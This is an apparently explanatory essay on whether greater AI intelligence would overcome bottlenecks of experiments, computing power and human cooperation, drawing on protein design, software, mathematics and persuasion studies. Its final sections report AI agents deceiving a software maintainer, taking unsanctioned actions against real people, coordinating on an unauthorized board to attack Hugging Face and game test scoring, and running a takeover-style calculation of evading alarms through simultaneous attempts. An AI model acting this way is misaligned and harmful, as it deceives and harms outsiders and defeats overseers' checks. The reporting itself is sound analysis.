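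Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Most proteins have thousands of atoms, so calculating exactly how they fold is infeasible. But in 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures from patterns in existing data, without solving Schrödinger's equation. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. It also compares related proteins from different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so these paired changes are evidence of the protein's shape.

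This result supports Yudkowsky on one important point. He says that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold. The critics had assumed that solving the problem required simulating the physics, but a system could learn patterns instead. A proof that an exact calculation is impossible therefore doesn't show that the underlying problem can't be solved.

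AlphaFold gives less support to the idea that thinking can do without experiments, because it learned from protein structures that people had determined by experiment. The American organization that helps run the archive of these structures has estimated that repeating one would cost about $100,000 on average, so reproducing the ones AlphaFold learned from would cost around $17 billion. An AI system today can use that work for almost nothing, but only for questions that people have already collected data on. Where no such archive exists, someone has to do the experiments first.

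### Does new technology need trial and error?

Yudkowsky has described how a real AI system could use a trick like the one with the vials. It would design proteins, order them online, and get somebody to mix them, producing a microscopic factory. In *Contra EY* (2022), Nikita Sokolsky objects that this assumes the designs would work without trial and error. *That Alien Message* makes the same assumption about its humans, who learn from the senders' experiments and use the senders' laboratories but never have to work through failed designs.

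Sokolsky accepts that people sometimes build things very quickly. During the Second World War, Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days. But Lockheed could draw on decades of experience with aircraft. The Wright brothers took four years to build their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. LEDs took at least 30 years to get from the laboratory to ordinary lighting. Sokolsky expects an AI to need at least 30 years before it can rely on robots instead of people, however intelligent it is.

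These histories are a poor guide to how long trial and error has to take. They include years when few people were working on the problem, or when inventors were waiting for money and better materials. The starting dates are also rather arbitrary. Sokolsky counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but the bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. He also said in 2022 that AlphaFold couldn't handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that attach to them, and that filling the gaps in our understanding of proteins would probably take decades of experiments. By 2024, AlphaFold 3 could predict many of these combinations, though predicting how proteins move and change shape is still difficult.

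His claim that new designs need testing is better supported. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues reported on RFdiffusion, an AI system that designs proteins. They used it to design proteins that would attach to particular targets, and 19% of the designs they tested did so, roughly a hundred times the success rate of earlier methods. At that rate, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one that works.

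Better thinking can greatly reduce the number of tests a new machine needs, but skipping them entirely requires either parts that are almost certain to work or a design that still works when some parts fail. Suppose a machine needs five new parts, and each has an independent 19% chance of working. The chance that all five work the first time is about one in 4,000. If better design raised each part's chance to 90%, the machine would have a 59% chance of working the first time, but a machine with 50 such parts would still have only a 0.5% chance.

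### Diminishing returns to thinking

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), who helped found *Wired* magazine, uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how the human body works just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. He puts the need for data more strongly than Amodei does, saying that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. He adds that a simulation can run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and that researchers still have to check it against the real world at real-world speed.

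Kelly's point about the need for checking is strong, but he exaggerates the importance of what simulations leave out. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about what the Moon is made of. His remark about colliders is also too strong. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and a collider found it only in 2012. They needed the collider to confirm the prediction, but they had worked out what to look for by thinking.

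Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that in realistic situations, so many variables affect each other that no physical computer could evaluate all the outcomes. For example, 300 yes-or-no choices have about 10^90 combinations. Doubling a computer's speed lets it check every combination for only one more choice in the same time, so returns to computing power fall very fast.

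That limit is less severe because intelligence doesn't work by checking everything. People ignore most of their options, and chess programs beat grandmasters after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen himself thinks that language models learn from human writing which things are relevant. His argument rules out perfect plans, but a superintelligence would only need better plans than its opponents have.

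Genewein and colleagues give a broader list of limits on any superintelligence. Much of it matches Amodei's, but they add that some problems need impractical amounts of computing and that others are logically impossible for any computer to solve. They point out that the computing limits often apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate answers can do much better. They also admit that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could achieve something specific, such as curing ageing.

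Genewein and colleagues use the term "Embodied Bottleneck" for the need to test new concepts against physical reality. An AI system with better hypotheses might need fewer experiments. They treat how far this would offset the bottleneck as an open question, and the answer probably differs a lot between fields.

### Laboratories that run themselves

AI can also speed up the experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. An early example was A-Lab in California, whose developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the automated analysis had misread the measurements.

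Clever design can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a self-driving laboratory that keeps changing the conditions of a chemical reaction and measures it continuously, whereas earlier systems waited for each reaction to finish. The group says the new method collects at least ten times as much data in the same time.

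In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project, in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory. They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut production costs by 40%. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, it needed three rounds to beat the previous best cost. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that each litre also yielded 27% more protein.

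R&D World reports that the work took six months, with little human intervention, and cut the cost of one standard test protein to $422 per gram. The robots averaged about 6,000 mixtures per round but only one round a month. They could run many experiments at once, but each round had to wait for the previous one to finish. The reactions were also small and suited to automation, unlike clinical trials.

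The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. The published savings also don't show how much came from GPT-5's reasoning and how much from testing so many mixtures. Self-driving laboratories were using simpler statistical methods to choose experiments long before language models could do it.

Developers still limit what these systems may do, because a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce materials or injure people. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) gave an AI agent control over measurements in a chemistry laboratory, within limits set by people. The agent chose measurements, interpreted the results, spotted failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants (chemicals that remove electrons from others). Chemists confirmed its interpretations,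 and its ranking matched the one from an ordinary analysis script. This is good evidence that the agent was reliable, though its ranking was no better than that of existing software.

For work that robots can't yet do, an AI system would need people who already have the practical skills, or would have to teach people those skills. There is little evidence on how well AI can do this teaching. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The groups were about equal in size, so the difference is roughly one person, and a modest benefit from AI is still possible. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may teach better.

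## Software and research when thinking becomes cheap

In 2026, AI systems could do a lot of cognitive work for much less than it costs to hire people. Software companies and mathematicians therefore came closer to testing the effect of extra thinking than historians can, because nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project with twice as much thinking and the same factories. Output in these fields should have jumped if a shortage of thinking was the main thing holding them back, and changed much less otherwise.

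### How far one input can replace another

Let *C* be the amount of cognitive work and *L* everything else a project needs, such as equipment, materials, permission, and the human work that AI can't do. Economists often combine two such inputs with a formula that, with equal weights, gives output *Y* as

Y = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other input, a producer minimizing costs will use about σ% more of it relative to that input.

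Suppose *C* and *L* both start at 1, so output is also 1, and only *C* grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2C/(C + 1). Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and unlimited thinking raises it to 2, the same ceiling that Amdahl's law gives when thinking is half the work. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so output grows without limit as the square root of *C*.

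| Elasticity | Output at C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000,000 | Unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and skeptics such as Mukunda is about this number. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as the table shows, elasticities of 0.9 and 1 give similar results for ten times as much thinking but completely different ones for unlimited thinking. Above 1, a project could produce something with no *L*, which is roughly what people mean by a superintelligence achieving things by thought alone.

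The elasticity may also rise with time. A laboratory that gets more thinking must at first use it on its existing machines and procedures, but over ten years it can redesign both, much as the smallpox campaign gradually came to rely on containment. The ceiling can also move for other reasons. If clever planning leads somebody to pay for twice as much *L*, the ceiling doubles. If AI learns to do tasks from *L*, the weight on *C* rises, which can lift the ceiling enormously, as in Jones's model.

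### More code, but not many more products

Programmers save their work in small steps called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit it as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it joins the main program. From time to time the team packages the program as a release for people to use.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used Microsoft's records of AI tool use to study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that edit files while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and submit a finished pull request. Commits rose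 by 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with autocomplete and supervised agents, and 180% with all three. The table shows how much of the increase remained at each stage.

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort in the next. In their model, AI does none of the work at the last two stages. The falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1.3 fit their formula if the earlier stage's output has a weight of about three quarters. With those values, an unlimited supply of pull requests would raise releases by only about a third, barely more than the 30% they observed. But this estimate assumes that people put no more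 effort into the later stages, and developers who spend less time typing code should have more time for that work.

Finished software then needs users, and making software easier to write doesn't give people more time to use it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have been slow to discover them.

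The study is large, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so some of the increase may come from developers adopting AI just as they were getting busier. Randomized trials by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) offer a partial check. Among 4,867 developers at three companies, those using an early autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. That is compatible with the later estimate for autocomplete, but it doesn't check the findings on agents. Release counts are also a crude measure, because a minor update and a new product each count as one, and the data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

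In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the firm between January 2024 and April 2026. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

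The firm reached about twice its earlier rate in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI, and the gain grew with practice. Extra days of work explained at most a fifth of the gain, and pull requests got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Most of the gain was in newer code, with very little in old code.

This doubling comes in the middle of the chain, so it fits with the much smaller rise in releases on GitHub. The doubling doesn't show that the firm sold more or better software. He and his colleagues also can't be sure how much of the gain AI caused, since developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. They consider the result an upper bound for the industry because the firm was keen on AI and didn't limit what developers could spend on it.

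Each code reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and within months automated reviews covered more of them than human reviews did. People increasingly approved code without comment, but developers didn't have to undo or repair more of it afterwards. When review became the bottleneck, the firm let AI do part of that too, which is how the elasticity could rise over time. It is less clear whether this was wise, because some software faults take years to show up, and people who review less carefully will also notice fewer of them.

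### Mathematics needs little besides thought

Mathematicians don't need laboratories, factories or customers. Checking proofs now takes little effort too, because people or AI systems can write them in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every logical step. *L* should therefore be as small in mathematics as in any field, and progress in 2026 was remarkably fast.

That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI-generated solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that finding these results cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Willison (2026) took this to be the price of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't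 said how many other problems it had tried without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

In September OpenAI announced a much bigger result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offered a proof that it can. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had tried its model on all six unsolved problems without expecting it to solve any.

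The number of agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000 during the 88 hours of work, and they wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The thinking was therefore cheap compared with hiring people, though the computing still cost millions of dollars. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already spent almost a year on closely related problems, using AI tools that included OpenAI's. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

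In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result without any such force. In the following days, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked this claim, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) added that the pair had not yet released a numerical calculation that the proof depends on. The stronger result should count as unverified.

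The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that determines how regularly prime numbers occur. He had produced it with Anthropic's model Claude in about six weeks. That August, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could make progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

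This claim is much better supported. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people ran the code successfully within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library. Several separately written programs then checked the logic, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof. The communities certified the proof as correct. In December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An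 AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians were still checking in late November. If it is correct, a human was able to prove the hypothesis too.

Between these announcements, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in them, whereas Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results in all. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

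Specialists have worked through one of the most important results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. To their surprise, it needed no new concepts. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." This is good evidence that thinking was the bottleneck, since the ideas were already available and nobody had managed to combine them.

A result in mathematical physics suggests the same. OpenAI says one of its models has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November, though the company hadn't released the 1,147-page written version. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. The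 physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," which is almost a direct statement of the marginal claim for this problem. But he thinks the other half of the problem, which has no comparable earlier work to build on, probably won't be solved for a long time.

Witten also doubts that the new proof will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. Mathematicians had likewise long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. A proof can be a great intellectual achievement without giving anyone much more ability to change the world. Breaking a code can be an exception, because someone may be able to use the result at once. Willison mentions that Anthropic had used Claude to discover weaknesses in cryptography, using $100,000 in tokens.

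Human understanding has also fallen behind. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand parts of his own proof, and the Yang–Mills committee says the same of the written proof it accepted. This hardly matters if mathematicians mainly want to know whether a statement is true. To learn why it is true, they still need somebody to read, explain and teach the ideas, and that work has not become 10,000 times faster.

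### When AI does AI research

AI research is the field where cheap thinking could matter most, because it produces more and better thinking. But unlike mathematicians, AI researchers have to test most ideas for improving a model by training models.

Each advance may also take more effort than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of components on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in output per researcher in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, the progress each researcher produced halved about every 13 years.

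Such a decline doesn't rule out rapid growth once AI systems do the research, because the number of researchers would grow too. Suppose they work only on software and the number of chips stays fixed. Whenever they make the software twice as efficient, twice as many of them can run on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, with twice as many researchers to supply it.

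If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times the effort of the last and takes twice as long, so progress slows. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs only 1.4 times the effort and takes about 71% as long. In that case, if the first doubling took a year, all later ones together would take less than two and a half years. That total includes infinitely many doublings, which is impossible in practice, so something must eventually make *r* fall.

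Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built a fuller version of this model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It includes the initial speed-up from automating research and a limit on how efficient software can become, and returns decline as software approaches that limit. Their range for *r*, 0.4 to 3.6, covers both fading and explosive growth. They think there is about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

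They make clear that these probabilities are informed guesses. The model is useful mainly because it shows which quantities matter, and *r* is very hard to measure. Past data show the combined effect of more researchers and more chips on progress, so it is difficult to say what either would have achieved alone.

The model also assumes full automation, which hadn't happened by 2026. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to argue that when only part of AI research speeds up, the remaining parts limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues also judge that the feedback loops in which AI speeds up the development of better AI are still too weak to sustain an acceleration. The software studies offer some support for this, since a large increase in code led to a much smaller increase in finished products.

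Human attention may be one of those remaining parts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that do AI research and development in the open. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Fewer than 30% of pull requests from contributors it calls "fleet operators" had a human review, but this group's rate was already low, at about 50%, in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The gap between AI-assisted and other work also disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so some of it may reflect who uses AI rather than how AI affects review.

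The results in mathematics don't show how good AI systems would be at this kind of research. Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical work of making AI models more efficient, in which case faster progress could follow within months. It also considers the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI research involves both, but researchers don't have a proof that a new training method will work.

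### Computing power as the disputed bottleneck

If AI systems did all the thinking in AI research, the main remaining bottleneck would be the chips needed for experiments. Let *C* now be research labour and *L* computing power, and suppose automation makes labour a thousand times more plentiful while the number of chips stays the same. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast, so a year's work takes six months. With an elasticity of 0.9, progress becomes about 17 times as fast and the same work takes three weeks. With an elasticity of 1, it becomes about 32 times as fast and the work takes less than two weeks.

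Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from what leading AI companies had spent on researchers and computing over the previous decade. Labour could easily replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Their data came from only a few companies, so they couldn't tell which version was right.

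People who expect a strong bottleneck argue that ideas which work in small models often fail in large ones. A company might test thousands of ideas on small models, but it would still have to train a model near full size to find out which are worth using. That run can take weeks or months and occupy a large share of the company's chips. As with drug trials, a brilliant researcher could choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

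The main reply is that better software lets the same chips do more. If researchers learn to train a given model with a tenth of the computing, they can run ten times as many experiments at that size. They could also stop hopeless runs earlier, find small experiments that more reliably predict the results of large ones, or fix mistakes that waste computing time. A company with few researchers has little reason to spend months of their time saving a few days of computing, but one with a million AI researchers would have good reason to. Estimates based on past data may therefore understate how far thinking can replace chips, because nobody has yet had such an incentive to try.

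This reply is plausible, but the savings only help if useful experiments don't grow just as fast. If each generation of models is ten times larger, a tenfold gain in efficiency leaves the number of full-scale experiments unchanged. The AI researchers also have to run on the same chips as the experiments. OpenAI's agents needed millions of dollars' worth of computing for a proof that required no experiments. A company running a million AI researchers all year would have to take many chips from its experiments or buy more, and new chip factories take years to build.

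## AI systems dealing with people and with each other

An AI system that lacked chips, money or laboratory workers would have to get them from people, by persuasion, payment, deception or force. The physicists who wanted an atomic bomb got their factories by convincing a government, and Cortés got most of his army by finding allies. If greater intelligence brought much more influence over people, many of the bottlenecks in the earlier cases would matter less.

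### Intelligence and leadership among humans

Sweden has unusually good data on whether clever people end up in charge. For decades, nearly all Swedish men took the army's tests at about 18, which measured reasoning and included an interview where a psychologist rated their character and social skills. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these scores and the men's heights to records of almost every man who ran a Swedish company. On reasoning, the psychologist's rating and height combined, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population, equivalent to an IQ of about 125. Chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals mainly in the psychologist's rating, rather than in reasoning.

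A score in the top 5% is high but not rare. Among a million men, 50,000 would score at least that high, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden. A 2014 draft of *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* by Adams and colleagues puts the same executives in the top 0.2% for pay and attributes less than a quarter of their extra pay to the three traits. Another draft puts the share at about a tenth. It also finds that for each median large-company chief executive, more than a hundred other corporate managers and executives had better traits.

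*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers everyone in Swedish municipal politics and the national parliament. An earlier draft, on municipal politicians alone, reported that they were on average significantly smarter than the population, and better leaders. But the Swedish data that Barak and Edelman cited put mayors and members of parliament below doctors and lawyers.

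Intelligence helps people get powerful jobs, but most of the difference between those who get them and those who don't comes from something else. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence. There are far more able people than top jobs, so who gets one must depend on connections and luck. Intelligence scores only rank people against each other, so they have no meaning for a mind far outside the human range. People also barely differ in some respects that might matter a great deal. For example, no chief executive can hold a thousand conversations at once, so we can't learn how useful that would be by studying chief executives.

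### Competing with debaters and fundraisers

Experiments on persuasion show how misleading the range of human ability can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 6,923 people recruited online to have text conversations with a stranger, without telling them whether the stranger was a human or an AI. In the main experiments, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, talked for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political instead.

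The human persuaders had strong incentives to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the ten positions themselves. They were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group.

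| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Individuals within a group typically differed by less than a point. The best single human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI systems averaged 13.9 in the same experiments. Someone who had studied only the humans might well have concluded that persuasive skill hardly varies and that nobody could do much better than 10 points.

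The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

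So the result supports the marginal claim less than it first appears to. When the AI systems wrote at human speed, they showed no sign of choosing better arguments than a well-prepared debater. But AI systems don't have to write at human speed, and a superintelligence might also choose better arguments.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

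Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policy positions again, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. When people from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

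### From changing an opinion to gaining obedience

Somebody who moves 13 points on a 100-point scale hasn't agreed to do anything, and 21 pence is a very small sacrifice. In its real campaigns for the charity, the same fundraising firm had collected an average of £36 from each donor. (That average leaves out everyone who refused, so it doesn't measure skill, but it shows how low the stakes were in the experiment.)

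An AI system attempting a takeover would need some people to do much more than the participants in the experiments did, perhaps to work for months on something that their colleagues, employers and governments were warning them against. The participants had volunteered to talk, had little to lose and heard nobody argue the other side. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured also faded over time, which would be a problem for a persuader who needed cooperation for a year.

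Repeated conversations might keep the persuasive effect from fading, or even increase it, though Hackenburg and colleagues say this still needs testing. Many people already talk to AI systems every day, and one system could talk to millions of them at once. It might also need to persuade only a few people in the right positions. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI systems can't persuade people they can't reach, and that online platforms may tighten their checks on who is writing. Rival groups could use persuasive AI too, in which case much of the advantage might go to the companies that build it and decide what it will argue for.

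People usually get labour by paying for it rather than through persuasion. The Manhattan Project hired most of its workers, whose roughly 200,000 person-years would cost $10 billion today at $50,000 per person-year. An AI system could also hire people without changing anyone's opinions, but it would first have to get that much money, and then spend it without banks or officials stopping it.

### The software maintainer who refused

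Deceiving people costs less than hiring them, and in July 2026 some AI agents tried to deceive people outside the laboratory. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing seven models on a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

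In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and to deceive one of the people who maintain the project into approving it, but that person refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

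The maintainer was much harder to persuade than Hackenburg's volunteers, probably because checking strangers' code was part of the job. But one refusal doesn't show that maintainers in general are safe, and AISI says that in several cases the agents failed only narrowly, because a person was being careful.

An AI system can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If each attempt to deceive somebody had a 2% chance of working, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. But suppose each attempt also had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the rest. If the system made its attempts one after another, its chance of succeeding before the first alarm could not exceed 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, however many attempts it made. It could avoid this limit by making all the attempts at once, before anyone had time to react, which would be easier with many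 agents working together.

### What 700 agents did together

That same month, a much larger group of agents did work together. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which turned out to be impossible, and intended each agent to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained private records. Most were looking for clues about how OpenAI would score their tests.

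Nearly all of this was coordination among copies. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents divided up the work, and one of them gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They agreed on rules for shared files and passed on notes when their time was running out. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began quickly joined in.

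Human groups often fail to cooperate because each member would rather let others do the work. Suppose an agent loses 10 points by running an experiment that gives 1 point to each of 500 agents, including itself. The group gains 490 points overall, but the agent loses 9, so a selfish agent would refuse. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents leaving the work to others. Some even ended their own runs to get information for the rest, giving up any chance of solving their own problem. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, picked out this "rational sacrifice" as one of the most striking findings.

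The sacrifices are less impressive than they sound, because many of these agents had already concluded that they were almost certain to fail. Others needed pressure. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead only after another agent insisted. A way to fool the scoring would also have helped all of the agents, so the incident doesn't show that copies would cooperate if their developers had given them conflicting goals. The figures cover only the 1,200 agents that found the message board and chose to use it, a small minority of those OpenAI launched.

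Working with copies also had a drawback. Within about four hours, the agents had found answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a second check would catch them cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI wasn't using, and by 13 July they still had no general method. People can share a false belief too, but agents that reason alike and read the same paper are especially likely to.

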